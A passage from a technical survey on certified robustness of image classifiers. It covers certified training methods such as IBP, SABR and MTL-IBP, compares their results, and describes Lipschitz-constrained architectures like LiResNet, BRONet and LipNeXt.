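The new version of the language removes the obstacle. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, define a grammar that includes products of variables, so a user can write an l2 ball as a sum of squares. For the toy network, the disc of radius 0.9 around the origin is

`(assert (<= (+ (* X[0] X[0]) (* X[1] X[1])) 0.81))`

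and for a CIFAR-10 image the sum has 3,072 squares. A tool must still recognise that this formula describes a ball. If it treats the squares as general nonlinear terms, or encloses the region in a box, it loses the tight bounds that the dual norm provides. In 2026 the tools handled most of the new language and fell back on the 1.0 files where they met something unfamiliar, and an l2 benchmark would have no such files.

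Until someone proposes an l2 benchmark, the competition results can't show how the leading verifiers compare on l2 balls. The ranking might well change, since tools that propagate boxes or other flat-sided shapes through the network would first have to enclose the ball in such a shape.

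## Training networks whose bounds are tight

The verifiers in the last two sections analyze a network as given, and they prove very little about most networks at useful radii. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) tested this on networks trained to resist attacks. A CIFAR-10 network trained at an l-infinity radius of 2/255 withstood AutoAttack on 73% of test images, but a branch-and-bound verifier with up to ten minutes per image certified 1.2% of the first 500. At 8/255, the figures were 42% and 0%.

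Adversarial training lowers the loss at one point per image, chosen by an attack, which does little to tighten bounds over the whole ball. It reduces the number of unstable ReLUs, but less than training on interval bounds does. On MNIST at a radius of 0.1, Mao and colleagues found that interval training left a third as many unstable ReLUs as a strong adversarial method did.

### Putting the bound into the loss

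Certified training adjusts the weights so that a computed bound on the margin rises. Let y be the true class of a training image, and let m_k be the score of y minus the score of a rival class k. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is

loss = log(1 + Σ over k of exp(−m_k)).

This loss falls whenever a margin rises. If b_k is a lower bound on m_k over the whole ball, then

highest loss in the ball ≤ log(1 + Σ over k of exp(−b_k)).

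Certified training minimises the right-hand side. A program can differentiate the bounds with respect to the weights, so ordinary gradient descent works.

Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, used interval bounds for b_k. Their loss has two parts:

L = κ · (loss at the image itself) + (1 − κ) · (loss at the IBP bounds).

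The weight κ starts at 1 and falls to 1/2 during training. The radius starts at 0, where the two parts are equal, and rises slowly to its target. Gowal and colleagues found this gradual increase necessary. With random initial weights, interval bounds are far too wide at the full radius, and the easiest way to narrow them is to shrink the network's weights until it gives nearly the same scores for every image. Mao and colleagues raise the radius during the first 20 of 70 passes through the data on MNIST, and during 80 of 160 on TinyImageNet. They also choose starting weights that keep the intervals from growing extremely wide, a technique that Shi, Wang and colleagues introduced in 2021.

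A variant of the toy network shows what this training does. Give x2 an adjustable weight t between 0 and 1:

g_t(x) = 2 − ReLU(x1 + t·x2) − ReLU(x1 − t·x2).

With t = 1, this is the network from the earlier sections. The true l-infinity radius at the origin is 1 for every t, but the IBP bound is 2 − 2(1 + t)·r, so IBP certifies only radii below 1/(1 + t). Gradient descent on the IBP loss therefore lowers t, which increases the certified radius at the origin without changing the true radius. At t = 0 the bound is exact.

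Lowering t also changes predictions elsewhere. The original network assigns the point (0, 3) to class B, but g_t does so only when t is above 2/3, and at those values IBP certifies less than 0.6. If (0, 3) is a training example of class B, the clean loss and the IBP loss pull t in opposite directions.

Training can find weights for which interval bound propagation (IBP) is nearly exact. Gowal and colleagues raised the best certified accuracy of a single CIFAR-10 network at a perturbation radius of 8/255 from 21.8% to 32.0%.

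### Looser bounds often train better

Tighter relaxations often make worse training losses than looser ones. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) trained the same MNIST network with several relaxations and certified it at an l-infinity radius of 0.3. They measured each relaxation's tightness on an ordinarily trained network by plotting the share of inputs certified against the radius and taking the area under the curve.

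| Relaxation used in training | Tightness (higher is tighter) | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| Fast-Lin | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% |

The hBox relaxation keeps exact linear expressions through stable ReLUs and uses intervals only at unstable ones, so it certifies everything that IBP certifies on any given network. The best possible network for hBox must therefore be at least as good as the best one for IBP. Training with hBox gave a lower result because it failed to find good enough weights. Jovanović and colleagues identify two properties that make finding them harder.

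The first is discontinuity. CROWN's rule for the lower line under an unstable ReLU switches between 0 and z. The lower line is 0 on the interval [−1.01, 1], with a minimum of 0, but z on [−1, 1.01], with a minimum of −1. A tiny change in the weights can therefore make the bound jump, and the gradient on one side of the jump does not reflect the jump. CROWN-IBP and hBox also have discontinuities.

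Fast-Lin's bound is continuous in the weights but highly sensitive to them. Its slope u/(u − l) depends on every earlier layer, and the backward pass multiplies these slopes, so the loss curves sharply as the weights change. IBP is continuous and uses each weight matrix only once, so its loss is much easier to optimize.

This explanation fits the results, but relaxations differ in many ways at once, and Jovanović and colleagues often made one property worse when they fixed another. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) also supports the explanation by showing that tight relaxations train much better when the loss is averaged over small random changes to the weights, which smooths out its jumps. However, Mao and colleagues still found intervals the most effective choice in 2025.

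The rule also has exceptions. CROWN-IBP training computes intervals for the hidden layers, then makes one backward CROWN pass from the output, and it often shifts towards plain IBP during training. In the benchmark by Mao and colleagues, it scored 57.1% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, compared with 56.0% for IBP, but only 32.6% at 8/255, compared with 35.3% for IBP.

### Mixing attacks with intervals

Newer methods combine IBP with an attack to make the training loss less strict than IBP's. The attack underestimates the worst-case loss because it may miss the worst point, and IBP overestimates it, so a mixture of the two can be closer to the true value.

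SABR, which Müller, Eckert and colleagues introduced in 2023, starts by running an attack. It then places a small box around the point that the attack found, with a radius of τ·r for some τ below 1, and moves the box if necessary so that it stays inside the ball. IBP runs on this small box only. On the toy network, suppose that the attack finds (r, 0), one of the worst points. The small box then gives a margin of

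2 − 2(1 + τ)·r,

compared with 2 − 4r from IBP on the whole ball and a true minimum of 2 − 2r.

MTL-IBP, which De Palma and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses the whole ball but mixes two losses:

L = (1 − α) · (loss at the attacked point) + α · (loss at the IBP bounds).

CC-IBP, a closely related method, mixes the margins instead of the losses. On the toy network it gives 2 − 2(1 + α)·r, the same as SABR with τ = α.

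The best hyperparameters depend strongly on the perturbation radius. When Mao and colleagues tuned these methods on CIFAR-10, MTL-IBP worked best with an α of 0.01 at radius 2/255 and 0.5 at 8/255. SABR worked best with a τ of 0.1 at the smaller radius and 0.7 at the larger.

Neither loss is an upper bound on the worst-case loss. On the toy network, an attack that starts to the left of the origin can get stuck because the margin is flat there. With τ at most 1/3, SABR would then compute a margin of 2 however large the ball is.

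A certificate can be sound even if the training loss isn't a valid bound on the worst-case loss, because the verifier never uses that loss. A sound verifier takes the trained weights and bounds the margin over the full ball around each test image. Even a valid training bound wouldn't certify test images, since it covers only the balls around training images. A misleading training loss can't make a certificate false, though it can reduce the number of images that the verifier certifies.

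Mao and colleagues ran verifiers of increasing strength on their CIFAR-10 networks at 2/255. The last column is the empirical robust accuracy.

| Training method | Certified by IBP | Certified by IBP with a final CROWN pass | Certified by branch and bound | Unbroken by attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 54.2% | 54.6% | 56.0% | 56.1% |
| SABR | 12.1% | 44.8% | 63.6% | 65.6% |
| MTL-IBP | 0.6% | 23.3% | 64.4% | 67.7% |

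IBP can certify almost none of the MTL-IBP network's predictions, but branch and bound certifies more of them than it does for either of the other two networks. The small interval term evidently keeps the network simple enough for a strong verifier to handle, even though its interval bounds remain loose. Training the network took about 10 hours on one graphics processor, but certification took about 75.

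### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Comparisons between these methods used to be unreliable, because papers used different verifiers, time limits and amounts of tuning. Mao and colleagues reran them all under the same conditions for their benchmark, CTBench, and nearly all scored higher than in their original papers. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) argue that a single result per method is misleading, because every method can trade clean accuracy for certified accuracy. They tried 300 settings for each method and dataset and kept the Pareto front, the settings that no other setting beats on both measures.

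Two other methods from 2026 use a teacher, an adversarially trained network of the same design. De Palma's CC-Dist adds a term to the CC-IBP loss that pulls the new network's internal features towards the teacher's. AD-CERT, by Melis and colleagues, replaces the attack term of the MTL-IBP loss with one that trains the new network to give the same class probabilities on an attacked image as the teacher gives on the original. If the teacher assigns 90% to the true class and 3% to a rival, the target margin is log 30, or about 3.4, whereas with ordinary labels the loss keeps falling as the margin grows.

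All results below come from versions of one seven-layer convolutional network under l-infinity perturbations. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy, in percent. Kaulen and colleagues list two settings for each method, and the table uses the one with the higher certified accuracy.

| Method | Source | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
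| IBP | Mao and colleagues | 67.5 / 56.0 | 48.5 / 35.3 | 26.8 / 19.8 |
| IBP | Kaulen and colleagues | 69.2 / 56.0 | 51.0 / 35.4 | 32.1 / 21.6 |
| CROWN-IBP | Mao and colleagues | 67.6 / 57.1 | 48.3 / 32.6 | 28.4 / 22.1 |
| CROWN-IBP | Kaulen and colleagues | 76.3 / 60.9 | 52.5 / 34.4 | 30.8 / 22.2 |
| SABR | Mao and colleagues | 77.9 / 63.6 | 52.7 / 35.3 | 30.6 / 21.0 |
| SABR | Kaulen and colleagues | 80.2 / 64.4 | 54.9 / 35.0 | 40.6 / 28.9 |
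| MTL-IBP | Mao and colleagues | 78.8 / 64.4 | 54.3 / 35.4 | 36.0 / 27.7 |
| MTL-IBP | Kaulen and colleagues | 79.9 / 64.5 | 54.2 / 35.3 | 39.8 / 30.7 |
| CC-Dist (mean of six runs) | De Palma | 81.6 / 64.4 | 55.2 / 35.1 | 43.9 / 27.6 |
| AD-CERT | Melis and colleagues | 79.2 / 65.1 | 53.7 / 35.8 | 40.1 / 28.2 |

Progress at 8/255 has nearly stopped. Gowal and colleagues reached 32.0% certified accuracy in 2018, and the best figure here is 35.8%. All four methods that Kaulen and colleagues tuned, including plain IBP, contribute to the combined Pareto front at this radius. Gains have been larger at small radii. On ImageNet photographs reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, certified accuracy at 1/255 rose from 6.1% in 2018 to 14.1% with CC-Dist.

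Tuning can matter as much as the method. SABR's certified accuracy on TinyImageNet rose from 21.0% to 28.9% when Kaulen and colleagues tuned it. A well-tuned MTL-IBP reaches 30.7% on that dataset, above the 28.2% that Melis and colleagues present as the best result, because their comparison uses the older CTBench figures. Melis and colleagues also report that AD-CERT beats CC-Dist by 5.4 points at 2/255 under identical conditions. Those conditions included settings chosen for AD-CERT, which probably explain most of the gap, since CC-Dist scored 59.8% under them and 64.4% in De Palma's own runs.

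Researchers commonly choose settings using the same test images on which they report results, which inflates those results. Kaulen and colleagues repeated their CIFAR-10 search at 2/255 using a fifth of the training images for tuning, and every front was worse than the one tuned on the test set. Part of the drop may come from having fewer images to train on.

### Random seeds and small gains

Le and Cao trained ten MNIST networks from different random seeds and found that their certified accuracy had a standard deviation of 28.9 percentage points. They also trained ten networks to detect frost in images of the surface of Mars, and there the standard deviation ranged from 4.9 to 11.8 points depending on the radius. The largest improvements in 11 papers on certified robustness ranged from 2.0 to 9.9 points, and none of those papers gave confidence intervals. Le and Cao conclude that such improvements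 are likely to be unconvincing.

That conclusion goes too far for the methods in this section, because all of Le and Cao's networks had ordinary training. On such networks, certified accuracy falls sharply over a narrow range of radii. The MNIST average fell from 81.6% at a radius of 0.006 to 22.3% at 0.008, or about 30 points for each 0.001. If a different seed shifts the radius at which this drop occurs by only 0.001, certified accuracy at a fixed radius changes by about as much as the standard deviation they found.

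Certified training gives much steadier results. Across three seeds per method, Mao and colleagues found standard deviations of at most 0.68 points in certified accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues found at most 0.5. De Palma's six runs of CC-Dist gave 95% confidence intervals of ±0.24 points at 2/255 and ±0.50 at 8/255.

SABR's lead of nearly eight points over IBP at 2/255 is therefore far too large to be due to the choice of seeds. A lead of less than one point from a single run, such as AD-CERT's 0.4-point lead over MTL-IBP in CTBench at 8/255, is weak evidence, especially since earlier papers often ran three seeds and reported the best. AD-CERT scored 35.8% in one of its authors' comparisons and 35.6% in another. Most of the ranking at 8/255 could change with new seeds.

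Le and Cao also tested whether a seed that does well on some images does well on others, by splitting their 100 test images in half. On MNIST, the correlations between the two halves were at least 0.97. On the Mars images, the correlation fell as low as 0.31, so picking the best seed on one set of images may help little on another.

### The cost in clean accuracy

Certified training makes networks less accurate on unaltered images. The table shows this clean accuracy for the same seven-layer design. The first three rows come from Mao and colleagues and the last from De Palma.

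| Training | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.3% | 91.3% | 48.0% |
| Adversarial | 88.7% | 78.7% | 46.8% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.8% | 54.3% | 36.0% |
| CC-Dist | 81.6% | 55.2% | 43.9% |

At 8/255, adversarial training lowers clean accuracy by about 13 points, and certified training lowers it by over 20 more without improving resistance to known attacks. De Palma's teacher at this radius withstood AutoAttack on 42% of images, against 37% for the certified student, and its clean accuracy was 23 points higher.

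Researchers disagree about how much of this loss of accuracy is unavoidable. Different methods fail on the same images, which suggests that some images are inherently hard. Mao and colleagues compared six certified training methods at 8/255 and found that none of the resulting networks could be certified on 5,206 of 10,000 test images. They would expect 766 such images if the failures were independent. But all six methods rely on intervals and use the same network design, so the overlap may instead reflect limits that the methods share.

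De Palma suspects that ReLU networks themselves may have fundamental limits at radius 8/255. Other kinds of network, covered in the next section, reach certified accuracy several percentage points higher at that radius, so the limit near 35% doesn't come from the images.

Intervals don't rule out accurate networks in principle. Jovanović and colleagues cite a theorem from 2020 that networks which IBP can certify are able to approximate any continuous function as closely as desired. The toy example shows how. The network

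2 − 2·ReLU(x1) − 1.5·ReLU(x2 − 1)

assigns (0, 3) to class B, as the original does, and IBP still certifies every l-infinity radius below 1 at the origin. The last unit is off throughout that ball, so it adds nothing to the interval. The conflict over t came from allowing the network too few kinds of change. The theorem doesn't limit the size of the network, however, or promise that gradient descent will find it.

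The loss of accuracy also nearly disappears on easy problems. On MNIST at a radius of 0.1, MTL-IBP reached 98.4% certified accuracy and 99.2% clean accuracy, compared with 99.5% clean accuracy for ordinary training. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the evidence suggests that the bounds and the training cause much of the loss. How much is unclear, because nobody knows the true robust accuracy of the adversarially trained networks.

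### Why l2 training took another route

All of these results are for l-infinity balls. The IBP loss is also easy to write for l2 balls, using the dual norm at the first layer, but the resulting intervals are very wide in a convolutional network.

If the first layer uses filters of 3 by 3 pixels, as in the largest CIFAR-10 network of Gowal and colleagues, each unit has 27 weights, one for each colour value in its input. An l2 attacker with a radius of 0.5 can concentrate the whole perturbation on those 27 values, so the unit's interval has a radius of 0.5·‖w‖2. An l-infinity ball of radius e gives an interval radius of at most e·√27·‖w‖2. The l2 intervals are therefore at least as wide as those for an l-infinity radius of 0.5/√27, or 24.5/255, which is three times the radius at which certified training already loses over a third of the clean accuracy.

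These intervals allow much larger changes than the l2 ball does. A perturbation that uses the whole l2 budget on one patch must leave the rest of the image unchanged, but IBP lets every unit in the layer move by its maximum at once. Linear bounds keep track of the shared budget, but using them as training losses brings back the jumps and the sensitivity that made them train worse for l-infinity. In 2025, Mao and colleagues knew of no scalable method for deterministic certified training for l2 and left it to future work. However, a multi-norm method by Jiang and colleagues, described in a later section, includes an l2 training loss.

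Most work on l2 certificates has avoided intervals. De Palma notes that Lipschitz bounds and randomized smoothing both work best for l2. A Lipschitz bound limits a single Euclidean length for the change in each layer's outputs, so a larger change in one unit leaves less room for change in the others.

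## Networks with a known Lipschitz constant

If a network has Lipschitz constant L, moving the input by a distance r moves its vector of class scores by at most L·r. Anyone who knows L can therefore certify an image by running the network once and dividing its margin by a multiple of L. The hard part is building an accurate network whose constant is both known and small.

### From the constant to the radius

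Here L measures changes in the input and in the scores by the same norm. The margin over a rival class is a linear function of the scores, with weight 1 on the predicted class and −1 on the rival. By the dual norm rule, it falls by at most L·r times the dual norm of these two weights, which is √2 for l2 and 2 for l-infinity. The prediction therefore holds at every radius below

m(x) / (√2·L) in l2

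m(x) / (2·L) in l-infinity.

If the l2 norm of the change in the scores is at most L·r, the gap between two scores shrinks most when each moves by L·r/√2 toward the other. If the l-infinity norm is limited to L·r instead, each score can move by the full L·r.

The margin alone does not determine the certified radius, because multiplying every score by ten also multiplies L by ten and leaves the radius unchanged. Brau and colleagues plot the margin around one CIFAR-10 image for two networks. An ordinary 56-layer network has a margin of 10.2 at the image, but the margin drops to zero within an l2 distance of about 0.07. A network with Lipschitz constant 1 has a certified radius of about 0.24 at the same image.

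### Multiplying the layers' constants

Computing the exact Lipschitz constant of a general network is NP-hard, so the usual substitute is an upper bound, the product of the layers' constants. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) uses this bound to certify networks that label every pixel of an image. If one layer stretches distances by at most L1 and the next by at most L2, the two together stretch them by at most L1·L2. A ReLU has constant 1 because it never moves two numbers further apart. An affine layer's constant is the operator norm of its weight matrix, the largest factor by which the matrix lengthens any vector. This norm is the largest singular value (the spectral norm) in l2 and the largest row sum of absolute weights in l-infinity.

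On the toy network, the first layer's weight matrix has rows (1, 1) and (1, −1) and multiplies the l2 norm of every vector by √2. The output 2 − y1 − y2 has weights of l2 norm √2, so the product is √2 · 1 · √2 = 2. The output is already the margin, so the extra factor for a pair of scores is not needed, and the certified l2 radius is 2/2 = 1, the true radius. In l-infinity, each row has an absolute sum of 2, as do the output weights, so the product is 4 and the certified radius is 0.5, the same as with IBP. The true l-infinity constant is only 2, because the gradient of the margin has an l1 norm of at most 2 in every wedge.

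The l2 product is exact here because the first layer stretches all directions equally. Most layers stretch some directions more than others, and the product is the total stretch when the direction each layer stretches most lines up with the direction the next layer stretches most. Suppose one layer doubles x1 and halves x2, and the next does the reverse. Together they return the input unchanged, but each has constant 2, so the product is 4. With ten such pairs, the product is about a million, although the network still returns its input unchanged.

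Random weights show the same effect. A wide square matrix with weights of ±1/√n, as in the earlier example on depth, has a spectral norm of about 2. The norms of ten such matrices multiply to about 1,024, but their product stretches no vector by more than a factor of about 5.3.

### Orthogonal layers

An orthogonal matrix Q satisfies QᵀQ = I, where Qᵀ is Q with its rows and columns exchanged and I is the identity matrix. It preserves the length of every vector, because ‖Qx‖² = xᵀQᵀQx = ‖x‖². A chain of orthogonal layers therefore also preserves length, so its l2 Lipschitz constant is exactly 1, the product of the layers' constants. A matrix whose norm is at most 1 may instead shrink vectors in most directions. If many layers do this, the signal becomes small and so does the margin, which makes the certified radius small even though the certificate still divides the margin by 1.

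Gradient descent changes weights freely and would soon spoil orthogonality. The Cayley map avoids this by computing Q from a matrix V that has no constraints:

A = V − Vᵀ

Q = (I − A)·(I + A)⁻¹

The matrix A is skew-symmetric, meaning that Aᵀ = −A, so z·(Az) = 0 for every vector z. Expanding the squares gives

‖z + Az‖² = ‖z‖² + ‖Az‖² = ‖z − Az‖².

Therefore I + A never sends a nonzero vector to zero, so it is invertible. For any x, let z = (I + A)⁻¹x. Then Qx = (I − A)z has the same length as (I + A)z = x. Q is therefore orthogonal for any V, and training can adjust V by ordinary gradient descent.

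With two inputs, A contains a single free number a, and Q is a rotation by 2 arctan(a). For a = 0.5, Q has rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6). For a = √2 − 1, Q rotates by 45 degrees, and multiplying it by √2 gives the toy network's first layer with its two units swapped. As Luo and colleagues note, the Cayley map can't produce any orthogonal matrix that exactly reverses some vector, so it can't produce the reflection that the layer includes when its units are in their original order.

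Convolutions need an extra step because making each filter orthogonal doesn't make the whole convolution orthogonal. A Fourier transform turns a convolution that wraps around the image edges into a separate matrix multiplication across the channels at each frequency. Applying the Cayley map to each of these matrices and transforming back gives an orthogonal convolution. Each such layer needs a forward and an inverse Fourier transform, both during training and when the network classifies an input.

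### Where the constraint sits

Brau and colleagues sort the methods by whether the constraint acts through the loss, the parameters or the optimiser.

A constraint in the loss is a penalty. Parseval networks add a multiple of ‖WᵀW − I‖² for each weight matrix W, which pulls the weights towards orthogonality without guaranteeing that they get there. GloRo, which Leino, Wang and Fredrikson introduced in 2021, leaves the weights free, estimates each layer's norm during training and puts the product into the loss. It estimates norms by power iteration, which approaches the true value from below. (A later section covers the false certificates that can result, along with other flaws in GloRo's code.)

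Most methods constrain the parameters, as the Cayley map does. Several other maps also turn a free matrix V into an orthogonal one:

| Method | Orthogonal matrix | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| Cayley | (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹, with A = V − Vᵀ | matrix inverse |
| SOC | I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + …, with the same A | series, cut off after a few terms |
| LOT | (VVᵀ)^(−1/2)·V | Newton's method, repeated steps |
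| BRO | I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ, with V narrower than it is tall | inverse of a smaller matrix |

Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, introduced the BRO layer, which reverses every vector in the column space of a matrix V and leaves vectors perpendicular to that space unchanged. They point out that truncating SOC's series can leave a layer with a Lipschitz constant above 1, and that LOT's Newton steps can lose orthogonality when the parameters are badly scaled. Other methods, including AOL, CPL, SLL and Sandwich, guarantee a constant of at most 1 without exact orthogonality.

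The choice among these maps had little effect on certified accuracy when Lai and colleagues put seven kinds of layer into the same network design, with the same loss and the same extra training data. Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an l2 radius of 36/255 ranged from 76.4% to 78.3%, with BRO highest. LOT was lowest, but it needed so much memory that its network had two main layers instead of six or twelve. *LDLT L-Lipschitz Network* (2025) adds another parameterisation, and one version of it ranks second to Sandwich and ahead of orthogonal layers in mean accuracy.

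Constraining the optimiser removes the map altogether. The weight matrix starts out orthogonal, and each update multiplies it by the exponential of a small skew-symmetric matrix, which is itself orthogonal. With two inputs, this amounts to turning the matrix by a small angle at every step. LipNeXt, described below, trains this way. (Randomized smoothing can also be seen as a Lipschitz constraint, one that comes from averaging over noise.)

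### Activations that preserve length

Orthogonal weights are of limited use if the activations between them discard part of the signal, as ReLUs do with negative values. To compute |x| with weights of norm 1, a network can form (x, −x)/√2, apply the ReLU and add the two results with weights of 1/√2. This gives |x|/2, which has half the slope that a Lipschitz constant of 1 allows, so the certified radius is also halved.

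The MaxMin activation sorts each pair of inputs, putting the larger value first. It only reorders its inputs, so it preserves their l2 norm. It maps (x, −x)/√2 to (|x|, −|x|)/√2, and output weights of 1/√2 and −1/√2 then give |x| exactly. A residual connection, which adds a layer's input to its output, also makes it possible to represent the absolute value with an ordinary ReLU, since x − 2·ReLU(x) = −|x|. CPL and SLL layers have this form.

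In principle, a two-class network need not give up any accuracy to have a constant of 1. For any decision boundary, the score can be the distance to it, positive on one side and negative on the other. This function has constant 1, and its certificate equals the true radius everywhere. Brau and colleagues cite a 2025 theorem that residual ReLU networks with constant 1 can approximate every single-output function with constant 1 on a bounded region. Whether the same holds for several outputs is still unknown. These results don't establish how large the network must be or whether training will find it. Hu, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet*, cite a 2021 result suggesting that a smooth fit to data with d input values takes about d times as many parameters as a non-smooth one.

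### Losses that enlarge the margin

A network with constant 1 still needs large margins. GloRo trains for them by adding an artificial class, written ⊥, that stands for "not certified". If class j has the highest score at x, then

f_⊥(x) = max over i ≠ j of (f_i(x) + ε·K_ji)

K_ji = ‖w_j − w_i‖ · K

where ε is the target radius, w_i is the list of output weights for class i and K is the product of the constants of all earlier layers. K_ji bounds how fast the margin between classes j and i can shrink. If f_j is still the highest score after ⊥ joins the list, no rival can overtake class j within ε, and the prediction is certified. GloRo trains with ordinary cross-entropy on the enlarged list.

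At the origin, the toy network scores class A at 2 and class B at 0, and K_AB is 2, so f_⊥ = 2ε. At ε = 0.8, f_⊥ is 1.6 and the network still outputs A. At ε = 1, which is the true radius, f_⊥ equals A's score.

Since f_⊥ depends on only one rival, training can push that rival down while another takes its place. Hu, Zou and colleagues found that early in training on TinyImageNet, with 200 classes, the closest rival changed from one pass through the data to the next for more than 30% of images. On CIFAR-10 it changed for about 10%. Their EMMA loss therefore raises every rival at once:

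loss = −log( exp(f_y) / Σ over i of exp(f_i + ε_i·K_yi) )

Here y is the true class, ε_y is 0, and each other ε_i is the radius that the network currently certifies against class i, limited to between 0 and ε. A rival class that is already ahead of the true class gets no addition, so training corrects mistakes before increasing robustness. Switching to EMMA raised certified accuracy from 28.8% to 30.3% on TinyImageNet, but only from 66.2% to 66.3% on CIFAR-10. We would expect this pattern if changing rivals were the problem.

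Lai and colleagues instead use a logit annealing loss, which gives less weight to images that already have large margins. They argue that a small Lipschitz constant limits how many images can have a large margin at once, so training shouldn't use the network's capacity to widen margins that are already large.

### LiResNet, BRONet and LipNeXt

Until 2023, adding layers to these networks didn't improve their certified accuracy. Deep image networks mostly use residual blocks that compute x + g(x), where g is a small network with its own activations. If g has Lipschitz constant K_g, the usual bound for the block is 1 + K_g. This bound is exact only if g can stretch a vector by a factor of K_g without changing its direction, which is unlikely in a space with thousands of dimensions. Hu, Zou and colleagues replaced g with a single convolution and moved the activation outside the block. The sum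 x + g(x) is then a convolution, and a program can compute its norm directly.

They called the resulting network LiResNet. On CIFAR-10 at 36/255, its certified accuracy rose from 65.5% with 6 blocks to 66.6% with 18. Conventional residual networks stayed near 60% at every depth. Plain convolutional networks fell from 64.0% with 6 blocks to 59.2% with 12, and failed to train with 18. LiResNet also produced the first deterministic results on full-size ImageNet, where it ran certification on all 50,000 validation images in less than a minute. BRONet, from Lai and colleagues, keeps a similar layout and uses BRO convolutions.

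Hu, Hu and Fredrikson presented LipNeXt, a network without convolutions, in January 2026. They proved that a single-channel convolution that wraps around the edges preserves the l2 norm only if its filter has one nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter only shifts the image and possibly flips its sign. LipNeXt therefore shifts a quarter of its channels by one pixel, with a sixteenth of all channels moving in each of four directions, and mixes channels with orthogonal matrices. Without the shifts, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 36/255 falls from 73.2% to 53.6%. The activation takes absolute values in three quarters of the channels. With half the channels instead, it would be equivalent to MaxMin, up to a rotation.

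Each update needs a matrix exponential, which normally takes a lot of computation. Because the updates are small, LipNeXt can approximate it with I + A + A²/2 for the smallest ones and a few more terms for larger ones. When A is skew-symmetric and small enough for the three-term formula, this approximation lengthens a vector by at most about two parts in ten million. These errors add up over many steps, so the program replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one after every pass through the data. A LipNeXt with a billion parameters takes 8.9 minutes per training pass through ImageNet on eight H100 processors, compared with 10.5 minutes for a BRONet with 86 million.

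The next table gives l2 results on CIFAR-10 in percent. The radii run from 36/255, or about 0.14, to 108/255, or about 0.42.

| Network | Parameters | Generated images | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL | 136M | no | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 |
| LiResNet (2024 version) | 83M | no | 81.0 | 69.8 | 56.3 | 42.9 |
| BRONet | 68M | no | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
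| LipNeXt | 64M | no | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
| LipNeXt | 256M | no | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| LiResNet (2024 version) | 83M | yes | 87.0 | 78.1 | 66.1 | 53.1 |
| BRONet | 68M | yes | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 |
| LipNeXt | 256M | yes | 88.2 | 79.2 | 68.0 | 54.9 |
| LipNeXt | 512M | yes | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |

At similar size and without extra data, LipNeXt leads BRONet by 0.6 points at radius 36/255 and by 3.4 at 108/255. AOL is still ahead at the largest radius because its training favours large margins, which lowers its clean accuracy by about ten points.

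Training on generated images affects certified accuracy more than the choice of network does. With the same network, adding millions of images from a diffusion model raises certified accuracy by 6 to 8 points at radius 36/255 and by 10 to 12 points at 108/255. In the 2023 LiResNet experiments, the diffusion model was trained only on the training images, so the gain there didn't come from outside data or test images. Larger networks also depend on the extra images. Without them, quadrupling LipNeXt's size improves clean accuracy but lowers certified accuracy at the two larger radii, a form of overfitting also seen in adversarial training.

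This gain probably has limits. Brau and colleagues cite a measurement in which doubling the training set added about five points of certified accuracy on CIFAR-10. The four million generated images used for LiResNet and BRONet are 80 times the original training set, or more than six doublings, but they add far less than five points per doubling. Either the gain per doubling shrinks as the dataset grows, or generated images improve accuracy less than real ones.

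On ImageNet, the LipNeXt team trained a separate network for each radius. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy, in percent:

| Network | Generated images | Radius 36/255 | Radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | no | 45.6 / 35.0 | 18.8 / 14.2 |
| BRONet | no | 49.3 / 37.6 | not reported |
| BRONet | yes | 52.3 / 40.7 | not reported |
| LipNeXt, 1 billion parameters | no | 55.9 / 40.3 | 40.2 / 21.1 |
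| LipNeXt, 2 billion parameters | no | 57.0 / 41.2 | 41.0 / 22.4 |

At radius 36/255, the largest LipNeXt's certified accuracy is only half a point higher than that of BRONet with generated images, though it has over 20 times as many parameters. Its clean accuracy is nearly five points higher. At radius 1, its certified accuracy is eight points higher than LiResNet's and its clean accuracy is more than twice as high, but it certifies fewer than one image in four.

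Certified accuracy seems to rise steadily with network size. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson trained 32-layer networks of increasing width on 400 of the ImageNet classes. Certified accuracy at radius 1 rose from 22.9% to 30.0% over four doublings of the parameter count, with each doubling adding between 1.6 and 2.0 points. Adding depth helped up to 64 layers but not beyond. On all 1,000 classes, going from one to two billion parameters added 1.3 points, so the trend may be weaker there.

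### Why attention doesn't fit

Standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant, which is an obstacle for transformers, otherwise the obvious networks to scale up. Because attention scores multiply queries by keys, the sensitivity of attention grows with the size of the input. For example, let three tokens have one feature each, equal to 0, s and −s, with all the attention weights set to 1. The first token's scores are all zero, so it averages the three values equally and outputs 0. Moving it to a small value t shifts the average towards s and changes the output by about (2s²/3 + 1/3)·t. Since s can be arbitrarily large, no constant covers every input.

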